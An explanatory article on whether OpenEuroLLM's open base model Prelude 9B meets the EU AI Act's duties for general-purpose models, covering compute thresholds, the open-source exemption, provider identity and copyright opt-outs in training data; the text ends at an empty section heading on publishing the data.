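# OpenEuroLLM and compliance with the EU AI Act for open general-purpose models

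## What OpenEuroLLM promises and the law it refers to

OpenEuroLLM is a European research consortium that builds large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the languages of the European Union and several others. The EU pays for a little over half of the work. The consortium publishes its models openly, so anyone can download, change and reuse them. Since its launch in February 2025, it has described them as compliant with EU rules, chiefly the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. In early December 2026 it released its first official model, Prelude 9B, which outsiders can examine to check that claim.

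### The consortium and its funding

Twenty organisations take part in OpenEuroLLM: eleven universities and research bodies, five companies, and four centres that host supercomputers for EuroHPC, the EU's shared high-performance computing programme. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and Peter Sarlin of the Finnish company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The other companies are Aleph Alpha Research and ellamind from Germany, LightOn from France and Prompsit Language Engineering from Spain. Work began on 1 February 2025 and runs for 36 months, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, the project page of ÚFAL, the Charles University institute in charge.

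OpenEuroLLM has a total budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The Czech education ministry provides co-funding. Both figures come from the European Commission's announcement of 3 February 2025, which AIwire reprinted as *OpenEuroLLM Awarded STEP Seal for Advancing Multilingual AI in Europe* (2025). The STEP Seal is an EU quality mark for funding proposals, meant to help a project attract more money.

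### The wording of the claim

Versions of the compliance claim differ in strength. At the launch, Milena Králíčková, the rector of Charles University, said the models would be "developed within Europe's robust regulatory framework". That commits the project to little, since anyone who develops a model in Europe must work within that framework. The Commission's announcement was more definite and named the AI Act.

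By July 2025 the consortium had committed itself more firmly. *Initial Catalogue and Analytics Reports for Existing Training Datasets* (Oepen, Bañón et al., 2025), deliverable D3.1, states that the models "will comply with Europe's regulatory framework, ensuring alignment with European values". Deliverables are the reports and releases that the project must submit to its funder. A second deliverable dated the same day, *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025), repeats the sentence and adds the objective of communicating "adherence to EU regulations and ethical AI principles". OpenEuroLLM's website uses just the word "compliant", alongside "truly open" and "diverse".

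A "regulatory framework" is not a law that anyone can look up. D3.1 becomes specific only in a later passage, on training data. There Oepen and colleagues promise that the final selection of data will adhere to:

- the Copyright Directive, which governs among other things the copying of works for automated analysis;
- the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data;
- the AI Act; and
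- the measures in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025, notably those on respecting opt-outs from web crawling.

The Code is voluntary for providers, so the last item goes beyond what the law requires. But the passage is narrower than the slogan on the website, because it covers only the choice of data, not how the finished model behaves or what documentation must accompany it.

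It also refers to a later "final" selection. D3.1 describes a catalogue of candidate datasets, and Oepen and colleagues state that including a dataset there is not a judgement on its legal suitability. To enter the catalogue, a dataset must be generally accessible, have clear terms of use or a licence, and carry no explicit restriction on modification or on training language models. These are sensible criteria for a catalogue, but they test the terms on which someone distributes a collection, not the rights of the people whose pages are in it.

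### Who does the compliance work, and when it is due

D3.1 leaves the harder legal questions to other parts of the project. It names task T1.5 (Legal Issues), task T3.4 (Training Data Regulatory Compliance) and task T4.3 (Dataset Composition). None of these has a public report of its own in the schedule, OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*. Of the eleven items listed there, these bear on compliance:

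| Due date | Deliverable | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2026 | Initial dataset release | Texts, with metadata, used to train the mid-project model |
| 31 July 2026 | First models | Tokenizers and model weights |
| 31 July 2027 | Final dataset release | Texts, with metadata, used to train the final models |
| 31 January 2028 | Final models | Tokenizers and model weights |
| 31 January 2028 | Training report | Details needed for "open publishing and regulatory compliance" |
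| 31 January 2028 | Evaluation report | Findings on "multilingual and regulatory aspects" |

(Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into the short pieces, called tokens, that a model processes.)

Both written accounts of compliance are due on the last day of the project, almost fourteen months after Prelude 9B came out. That schedule may suit a research grant, but the AI Act's duties apply to each model that a developer places on the EU market. A report in 2028 can explain how the consortium met those duties for Prelude, but it cannot replace anything that was due at release.

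### The AI Act in outline

The Act treats a model, which is the trained network, separately from a system built around it, such as a chatbot with a user interface or a program that sorts job applications. The best-known parts of the Act concern systems and their uses. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring down to uses with little or no risk.

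A shorter set of rules covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. A company that turned Prelude into a recruitment tool would be making an AI system, so it would also have to look at the rules on high-risk uses.

The rules on models apply to the provider, meaning the person or body that develops a GPAI model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. The definition in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) expressly includes public authorities and agencies. It is less obvious who the provider is when the developer is a consortium. On the page for Prelude's early checkpoints, OpenEuroLLM lists the developer only as "OpenEuroLLM", a name shared by twenty organisations.

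Every provider has three main duties, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists them:

- draw up technical documentation;
- put a copyright policy in place; and
- publish a summary of the content used for training (the public summary).

The Act exempts providers of qualifying open models from the documentation duty, but not from the other two. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents.

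These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). It exercises these powers through its AI Office, which supervises GPAI models and can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

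An amending law known as the AI Omnibus has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the date when enforcement begins for GPAI models, so both the duties and the means of enforcing them were in place when Prelude 9B was released.

### No certificate for models

None of the duties on the Commission's list requires a provider to obtain a certificate, licence or approval before releasing a GPAI model. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale, but it has no equivalent for GPAI models. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, but they do not need its permission. A provider decides for itself that it has met its duties, publishes the model, and answers to the AI Office afterwards if the office asks.

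The Commission has issued guidelines on how it interprets the rules for models, and it will base its enforcement on them. However, the Commission notes in its *General FAQ* that the guidelines are not binding, that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case needs its own assessment.

"Compliant" is therefore the provider's own statement, not the result of an official check. It still has some weight, because a provider that gets it wrong risks a fine and outsiders can inspect whatever the law requires the provider to publish.

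EU funding does not change this. The Commission gives the STEP Seal to proposals that meet the quality requirements of a funding call, so it was judging a plan before any model existed. The consortium's publications carry a disclaimer that their contents are its sole responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the EU's opinion.

### What "European values" means here

Nearly every version of the claim pairs compliance with "European values". The project's documents give this phrase a more modest meaning than a reader might expect, since it could suggest democracy, equality or the rule of law, and a model trained to answer accordingly.

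The Commission's announcement listed the values as "transparency, openness and accessibility". Králíčková's list at the launch had community involvement in place of accessibility. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) lists the "guiding values" as transparency, openness and community collaboration. All of these describe how the consortium works and what it publishes. On its website, the project also promises to preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity", and it aims to cover every official EU language, including small ones that commercial developers may serve poorly.

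Only one of the stated goals comes close to addressing how the models behave. OpenEuroLLM wants to extend the evaluation results available in these languages, including results on AI safety and on alignment with the AI Act and European AI standards. The project promises to measure these things, but it has not published a list of values that a model's answers should reflect or a score that would count as a pass.

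The AI Act contains no test of a model's opinions. Its opening recital mentions Union values as part of the law's purpose, but the three duties of an ordinary GPAI provider concern documents, copyright and training data. The provisions closest to a moral judgement, such as the bans on manipulation and social scoring, apply to practices and systems. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider threats to fundamental rights, but as part of a duty to manage risk.

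Officials have nonetheless helped to blur this distinction. When the Commission published its guidelines for GPAI providers, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they would help ensure that models are "safe, transparent, and aligned with European values", as quoted in EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. This is unobjectionable as a political aim, but it overstates what the law requires of a model like Prelude. A developer can meet every duty on the Commission's list with a model that has had no training in values.

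### Prelude 9B

Prelude 9B is such a model. It has 9.095 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and handles only text. The consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of text, using 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer at the Cineca centre in Italy. Its design closely follows Qwen 3, a family of Chinese open models, but the consortium trained the weights itself. The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification.

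OpenEuroLLM's release notice, *Prelude 9B*, states that the model "has not been instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered". Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to carry out requests. Alignment is training that steers its behaviour towards what its developers want, including the refusal of harmful requests. Without these, Prelude is a base model that predicts what comes next in a text, and it will continue a dangerous or hateful passage as readily as a harmless one. The consortium warns against using it as a chatbot without more training and safety measures, and against relying on it for high-stakes decisions. It plans to release a post-trained version within weeks.

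This is normal for a base model, and researchers often prefer one whose behavior nobody has yet shaped. But it limits what "alignment with European values" can mean for the first release. The phrase can refer to the openness of the work and the languages covered, but not to the model's behavior, which the consortium has not tried to shape. The model covers 35 languages by the release notice's count, though English, mathematics and code make up 80 percent of the training mix. The benchmarks named in the notice, such as Belebele for reading comprehension and MultiBLiMP for grammar, test language and knowledge. None tests safety or alignment with the AI Act, so the notice does not show whether the model meets that part of the promise.

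OpenEuroLLM missed its own deadline of 31 July 2026 for a first model, though the length of the delay depends on what counts as one. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the model's official release to 3 December, while GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) dates it to 2 December. Either date means a delay of about four months.

The schedule, however, requires only an "initial release" of tokenizers and model weights, and OpenEuroLLM had put some checkpoints of Prelude (copies saved partway through training) online while the model was still being trained. The consortium labelled these as work in progress, meant for studying how training unfolds and not for deployment. If they count as an initial release, the delay was shorter, but a business waiting for European AI would have expected a finished model.

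The delay did not change which duties applied, since those had been in force for a year, but it did change the supervision. A release on 31 July would have come two days before the AI Office gained its powers, and the actual release came four months after.

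## Working out which AI Act duties apply to Prelude 9B

The duties that apply to Prelude 9B depend on how much computation went into it, who released it, for what purpose and on what terms. OpenEuroLLM has to assess this itself, and its main aid is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for these guidelines, which looks like a mistake because the threshold and exemptions it describes are those of the 2025 text.

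### Is Prelude a general-purpose model?

The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Because these qualities are hard to measure, the Commission uses training compute as a rough substitute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model probably counts as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

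For models of Prelude's type, the guidelines offer a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six arises because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. For Prelude this gives:

6 × 9.095 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

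That is 5.5 times the Commission's figure. Providers' estimates may be off by up to 30 percent, but even then Prelude would be at 3.8 × 10^23 or more.

A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess is not a GPAI model, however much compute went into training it. Prelude has no such narrow purpose. It resembles the guidelines' example of a model in scope, which is trained on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources.

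Recital 98 of the Act treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from large amounts of data by self-supervision, which for a language model means predicting text. A base model fits this description, even though it cannot follow instructions and so might seem to perform no task competently. The later instruction-tuned version will not count as a new model, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

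### How far Prelude is from systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Prelude's training used about one-eighteenth of that. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but it is unlikely to designate a 9-billion-parameter base model.

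Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards the 10^23 figure. For the 10^25 threshold, a provider must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (text generated by another model), including any data it discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible.

The question is relevant because Prelude's training mix includes MultiSynt/MT, a collection of machine-translated text. According to Cornelißen, OpenEuroLLM has published the data for the main training phase but is still packing the data for annealing, the last stage of pre-training, which uses a selected data mix. Any synthetic text not yet public would therefore count for now.

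Counting the compute used to generate training text could hardly change the result. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a generator with 70 billion parameters would have to produce more than 67 trillion tokens, almost seven times Prelude's whole training set, to bring Prelude's total to 10^25 operations.

OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude* page announces a larger next model, with 32 billion parameters. By the same formula, it would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 52 trillion tokens. If it trained on 10 trillion tokens, as Prelude did, it would use about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

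The project's supply of compute does not rule out crossing the threshold, however. OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported a grant of more than 10 million GPU hours on four EuroHPC supercomputers. If chips run at half their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, 10 million hours yield about 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's A100 chips and 1.8 × 10^25 on the faster H100. To cross the threshold, OpenEuroLLM would have to use more than half of such an allocation to train a single model on chips as fast as the H100. It would then lose the open-source exemption and have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would cross the threshold.

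### Does the research exclusion apply?

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not cover models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If this exclusion covered Prelude, OpenEuroLLM would have none of the duties of a GPAI provider.

Some evidence supports this reading. OpenEuroLLM calls Prelude "experimental", and Cornelißen describes it as a "research foundation for downstream fine-tuning". More than half of the consortium's members are universities and research bodies. Hugging Face, which hosts the model, also takes a generous view in its guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025). Under the guide, a model falls outside the Act when its development is "primarily" aimed at releasing a scientific artifact,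 notably in academic and non-profit settings.

But the Act's word is "sole", which is much stricter than "primarily", and OpenEuroLLM has other purposes. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* lists models "ready to be fine-tuned to a wide range of applications" among the project's goals. The licence allows anyone to sell products built on Prelude, and five companies belong to the consortium. The EU's share of the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which exists to bring digital technology into use, and not from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. The word "experimental" describes how mature the model is, but it does not make research the model's only purpose.

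Article 2(8) also excludes research and development before a model is placed on the market. This exclusion covers Prelude's training but ends with its release, because the European Commission counts the first upload to a public hub for direct download as placing a model on the market.

OpenEuroLLM put checkpoints online during training, which may have started the duties before the official release. However, it described those files as a "WIP Research Artifact" (work in progress) and not for production use, so the research exclusion fits them better than it fits the finished model.

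A stronger argument against the duties is that supplying Prelude 9B may not count as a "commercial activity". Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market only if it supplies the model in the course of such an activity, whether or not it charges for it. Hugging Face calls the limits of this term a somewhat open question. Its guide cites the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Recital 18 of that law does not treat open-source software as a commercial activity when its manufacturer makes no money from it. The guide also cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which non-profit bodies can act commercially if they operate in a business context. The relevant factors include how regularly they supply the product, what kind of product it is and what they intend.

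On those criteria, Prelude looks more like a product than a hobbyist's upload, because OpenEuroLLM plans a series of models and wants others to build applications on them. The AI Act's open-source exemption also suggests that the Act covers Prelude. The exemption covers only models from which the provider makes no money, and it leaves two duties in place. If free release without monetisation always put a model outside the Act, the exemption would apply to almost nothing. The safer conclusion is that the Act applies, as OpenEuroLLM assumes in promising to comply with it.

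### Who is the provider?

Under the guidelines, if several organisations develop a model for a consortium that then places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The consortium itself may be the provider instead, and the European Commission requires a case-by-case assessment.

Charles University would usually be the provider of Prelude. But arguably the consortium is, because a provider releases a model under its own name, and Prelude carries the name OpenEuroLLM. The Act's definition of a provider also covers an "other body", not only a person or company. Hugging Face is not the provider, since the guidelines assign that role to whoever develops and uploads a model, not to the host.

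The release notice names no legal entity as the provider, so it is unclear who must adopt the copyright policy, answer the AI Office's questions and pay any fine. OpenEuroLLM could settle most of the doubt with one sentence on the model's page naming the provider.

### The four duties and the open-source exemption

Article 53(1) of the Act lists four duties, two of which concern documentation. The exemption in Article 53(2) removes those two:

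| Point in Article 53(1) | Duty | Applies to a qualifying open model? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation for the AI Office and national authorities | No |
| (b) | Give information to companies that want to build the model into their AI systems | No |
| (c) | Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes |
| (d) | Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | Yes |

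To qualify, the provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. It must not monetise the model, and the model must not pose systemic risk.

The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Banning commercial use would disqualify it, as would requiring large users to get a separate licence. Apache 2.0 contains neither restriction, and Hugging Face names it among the licences likely to qualify.

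OpenEuroLLM has published the weights and a detailed description of the architecture, including the number of layers and the vocabulary size. The public information on use must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. The release notice describes a text-only model, warns that its fluent output may be inaccurate, names three common software packages that can run it, and links to evaluation scores. This appears sufficient, although the Commission sets no exact length or format.

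**Monetisation.** OpenEuroLLM offers Prelude free of charge. The Commission's examples of monetisation include paid licences for commercial users, compulsory support contracts and hosting only on a site that charges or shows advertisements. Making access conditional on collecting personal data generally counts too. Public grants are not among the examples. A company in the consortium could sell optional support without endangering the exemption, as long as Prelude stayed free and usable without that support.

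Prelude therefore appears to qualify for the exemption, which leaves OpenEuroLLM with two duties, the copyright policy and the public summary of training data. According to the European Commission, these duties remain because a developer can release a model under an open licence without revealing what data went into it or how they respected copyright. The exemption does not require open training data, so the missing annealing data does not affect OpenEuroLLM's right to it, though it may matter for the public summary.

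OpenEuroLLM has voluntarily published much of what the documentation duties would have covered, including its training configuration and logs. But a company building on Prelude cannot demand more. If it needs a missing detail for a high-risk system, it must ask the consortium or run its own tests on the model.

### The Code of Practice

A provider may use the Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. The Code has three chapters, and *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, sets out whom each concerns:

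- Transparency helps providers with the documentation duties, from which OpenEuroLLM appears to be exempt.
- Copyright helps them with the copyright policy, which OpenEuroLLM must have.
- Safety and Security concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

The public summary has its own template, separate from the Code. So the Copyright chapter is the only one that OpenEuroLLM needs.

As of September 2026, the Commission lists 21 signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list does not include OpenEuroLLM, Charles University or AMD, whose subsidiary co-leads the project. It does include Aleph Alpha, whose research arm belongs to the consortium, but that signature covers Aleph Alpha's own obligations as a provider, not a model released by OpenEuroLLM. The Commission says some signatures may take time to appear.

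OpenEuroLLM breaks no rule by staying off the list of signatories, but its absence is odd because Oepen and colleagues promised that the choice of training data would adhere to the Code's measures. OpenEuroLLM can follow those measures without signing, but it then has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares a provider's practices with the Code's measures, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information.

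Non-signatories send their reports through a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, so the lack of a public report does not show whether OpenEuroLLM has sent one.

### When someone else modifies Prelude

Prelude is meant as a starting point for other developers, most of whom will not become GPAI providers by adapting it. Under the guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Prelude, that threshold is about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

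Suppose a legal publisher trains all of Prelude's parameters on 10 billion tokens of court decisions. By the same formula, this takes about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/330 of the threshold. The publisher may have duties for the AI system it builds, but it does not have the duties of a GPAI model provider.

A developer modifying Prelude 9B would need to train it on about 3.3 trillion tokens before taking on a provider's duties under the AI Act. The developer would then need its own copyright policy and public summary of training data, but only for the data it had added. Apache 2.0 would allow it to keep the modified model closed, but it would then lose the open-source exemption and also have to document its changes.

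If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission replaces the limit with a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. OpenEuroLLM publishes the number of parameters and tokens, so modifiers can estimate the compute and use a limit more than five times higher.

### Fines, the Digital Omnibus and enforcement

The maximum fine for any provider with an annual turnover below €500 million is €15 million, about 40 percent of OpenEuroLLM's total budget. A first mistake is unlikely to cost that much, since the European Commission promises a staged and proportionate approach and may reduce a fine for a provider that has carried out commitments under the Code.

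The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change the duties on open models in Article 53. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in this article. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus does expand the AI Office's enforcement role.

Critics can fairly object that self-declared compliance is hard to enforce when the model is open. The exemption removes the duty to prepare the technical file that a regulator would normally request first. The Commission can order a recall, but OpenEuroLLM could only take Prelude off its own pages, not retrieve the copies that others had downloaded and may lawfully pass on. The Act gives companies that build on a model the right to complain to the AI Office, but not writers who suspect that a model was trained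 on their books.

Providers of open and closed models both assess themselves, but outsiders can check far less of the work on closed models. Anyone can repeat the compute estimate for Prelude, read its licence, test its weights and inspect the data published so far. Exempt providers must still cooperate with the Commission, which can demand information and evaluate their models.

This answer is good for everything OpenEuroLLM has made public, but weaker for the copyright policy, which Article 53 requires a provider to put in place but not to publish.

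## Meeting the copyright duty with web-crawled data

Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider to have a copyright policy, in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". An opt-out is a rightsholder's statement that others may not copy a work for automated analysis. Websites often express opt-outs in robots.txt, a file that lists pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should not visit.

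The Act's copyright duty is separate from copyright law. The AI Office checks whether a provider has met the duty, but recital 108 rules out a work-by-work review of the training data. A novelist who finds their book in the data would have to sue in a national court. A provider could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still lose a copyright case.

### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Training involves copying, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. The 2019 Copyright Directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work.

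| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Opt-outs | No effect | Binding |
| Keeping copies | Allowed for research, including checking results, if stored securely | Only for as long as the mining requires |
| Sharing copies | No express right | No express right |

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act refers only to opt-outs under Article 4 of the Directive. A provider that can rely on its Article 3 might therefore argue that it has no opt-outs to respect, though it would still need a copyright policy.

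### The Code's copyright measures

The Copyright chapter of the Code of Practice turns the duty into five measures. A signatory commits to:

1. write its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it;
2. crawl only lawfully accessible content, which means respecting paywalls and avoiding sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers;
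3. use crawlers that obey robots.txt, and respect other established machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata;
4. take technical precautions against infringing output and, for an open model, warn users in the documentation against infringing uses; and
5. name a contact to whom rightsholders can complain.

The second and third measures apply to signatories that "use web-crawlers or have such web-crawlers used on their behalf". OpenEuroLLM does neither. Much of its data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies large parts of the web for anyone to use and does not act on the consortium's instructions. On this wording, the measures would not bind OpenEuroLLM even if it signed the Code. The third draft of the Code had a separate measure on data crawled by others, but the final version does not.

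Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act covers a provider's compliance with copyright law as a whole, so it also applies to a developer that downloads a ready-made dataset and thereby makes its own copy of every work in it. In deliverable D3.1, OpenEuroLLM also promised to follow the Code's practices on opt-outs. That promise would mean little if it covered only crawling, which the consortium does not do.

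### How OpenEuroLLM handles opt-outs

*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) gives the fullest account of the consortium's practice. Drabczyk and Tarkowski conducted eight interviews covering seven European projects, including OpenEuroLLM, for the organisations Centrum Cyfrowe and Open Future. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for broader copyright exceptions, commissioned the study (COMMUNIA, *New study*). The study relies on developers' accounts of their own projects and appeared five months before Prelude's release.

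OpenEuroLLM trains on existing web crawls because its budget doesn't cover crawling the web or buying licences. The crawls come from Common Crawl, the Internet Archive and smaller projects, usually through datasets that others have cleaned. One of these datasets is HPLT, a multilingual collection that some consortium members helped create.

The consortium assumes that Article 3 covers the training, but it still aims to leave out works whose owners have opted out under Article 4. To do so, it relies largely on Common Crawl's practice of obeying robots.txt, and it assumes that the makers of its datasets have cleaned them properly. Some of the HPLT data is older than the exception, so the consortium also went back through the crawl files and removed domains whose robots.txt refused access.

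That clean-up went beyond what the Code's crawling measures would have required. But it covered only part of one dataset, and Drabczyk and Tarkowski give no figure for the domains removed. For other large sources, such as DCLM and Nemotron-CC, the consortium depends on the work of Common Crawl and the datasets' makers.

### Which exception covers the training?

OpenEuroLLM's reliance on Article 3 is open to challenge. Nine of its twenty members are companies or computing centres, although recital 11 of the Directive allows research organisations to use private partners for the mining. The project's purpose is a bigger problem, because the Digital Europe Programme funds it on condition that the model is available for commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with an exception for scientific research.

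Other projects have concluded that commercial use puts them under Article 4. The consortium behind PLLUM, a family of Polish models, includes only research institutions but chose Article 4 so that businesses could use the models. The German project SOOFI started under Article 3 and later switched to Article 4 because it was unsure whether the research exception allows an open release for commercial use. According to COMMUNIA, university lawyers frequently advise against relying on Article 3 for this reason.

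Drabczyk and Tarkowski are inconsistent about how unusual OpenEuroLLM's reliance on Article 3 is. They write that OpenEuroLLM and GAMS, a Slovenian project, both rely on it, but elsewhere they write that all but one of the projects using the exceptions chose Article 4. The consortium's legal position may be less settled than they suggest.

A German ruling gives OpenEuroLLM some support. A photographer had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI, for copying a picture. Mäkitalo-Saarinen's *Text and Data Mining for AI Training* reports that in December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg agreed that the research exception covered the copying. But the court limited its reasoning to the steps before training.

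Respecting opt-outs gives the consortium a fallback if a court rejects its reliance on Article 3. The training could still be lawful under Article 4, provided that the consortium had removed every work with a valid opt-out, but it would have to delete its copies once the mining was over.

### The case before the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on whether text and data mining includes the training of language models. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, raises this question under Article 4. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news sites, claims that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers.

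In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that the Court reject the two questions on training as hypothetical, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles, and the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which does not include training. Wolters Kluwer's earlier commentary *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had also found little connection between the training question and the facts.

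Szpunar nevertheless addressed the question for completeness and concluded that the exception generally allows training on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that this applies only if developers avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, do not get around technical protection, and respect machine-readable opt-outs.

This helps OpenEuroLLM because it strengthens the fallback under Article 4. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) does not bind the Court, whose judges have only begun to deliberate, and it describes some of its views on hypothetical matters as provisional. If the judges accept the advice to reject the training questions, they will decide the case without ruling on training. Those questions also do not address whether Article 3 covers a research consortium that builds a model for commercial use.

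### How opted-out works can stay in the data

Robots.txt is only one way to opt out. Article 4 requires an express reservation in an appropriate form, such as a machine-readable one for online content, so a rightsholder can also use a page's metadata. It is unclear whether a sentence in a site's terms of use is enough. The Hamburg court held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not merely detect it, and the photographer had not shown that machines could interpret one in 2021. KIberblick reports that Szpunar would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them, so more written notices may count as the technology improves.

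Finding these notices is difficult. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) reports that no readily available crawling tool can recognise every kind of machine-readable opt-out with an acceptable error rate, and concludes that relying on Common Crawl's respect for robots.txt may not be enough. One developer interviewed by Drabczyk and Tarkowski said that filtering by written notices would use up a significant part of the whole project's computing budget.

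Robots.txt can be ambiguous, because a site can address crawlers by name. If a publisher blocks only the crawlers of OpenAI and Google, Common Crawl will still collect its pages. The law may favour the developer in such cases. In a 2024 case against HowardsHome, the Amsterdam District Court held that an opt-out aimed at "big AI bots" did not cover the defendant's bot, as Mäkitalo-Saarinen explains. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now plan to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, according to KIberblick. The signal should make future opt-outs clearer, but it came too late for the crawls behind Prelude, which has a knowledge cutoff of late 2025.

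Old crawls also contain pages copied before their owners opted out. Suppose Common Crawl copied a news site in 2018 and the site blocked crawlers in 2023. The site had not opted out when it was first copied, but a developer who downloads the dataset in 2025 makes a new copy after the owner has objected. It is uncertain whether the later opt-out applies to that copy. The consortium's work on HPLT addressed this problem for some domains through filtering, but one interviewee in the study thought this was impossible for pages crawled before the opt-out rules existed.

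Copies on other sites are even harder to catch because robots.txt applies to websites rather than individual works. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but a blog has reposted one of its articles, a crawler visiting the blog will check only the blog's robots.txt. To find such copies, a developer would have to compare the text of the whole dataset with a list of opted-out works, and no such list exists.

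Machine translation can reproduce copyright problems in other languages. OpenEuroLLM needed an extra 100 billion words for each language other than English, French, Italian, Spanish and German, and obtained them by translating Nemotron-CC, a dataset derived from Common Crawl. If an English article should not have been in Nemotron-CC, its translations should not be in the training data either, but a search for the English text will not find them. It is also unclear whether exceptions that allow "reproductions" cover translation, which copyright law often treats as a separate right.

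Finally, a model can memorise passages and repeat them. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs almost word for word. Mäkitalo-Saarinen reports that the court accepted training in general as text and data mining, but not memorising particular works. OpenAI said it would appeal.

If that reasoning stands, it creates a greater difficulty for open models. A company that runs a closed chatbot can filter the chatbot's answers, but anyone who downloads Prelude also receives whatever text its weights have memorised. Developers can reduce the risk by removing duplicates from the training data, since models memorise repeated passages more readily, but they cannot eliminate it. The Code's fourth measure calls for providers of open models to warn users against infringing uses. OpenEuroLLM's release notice contains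 no such warning, though one elsewhere in the documentation would satisfy the measure.

### Publishing the data

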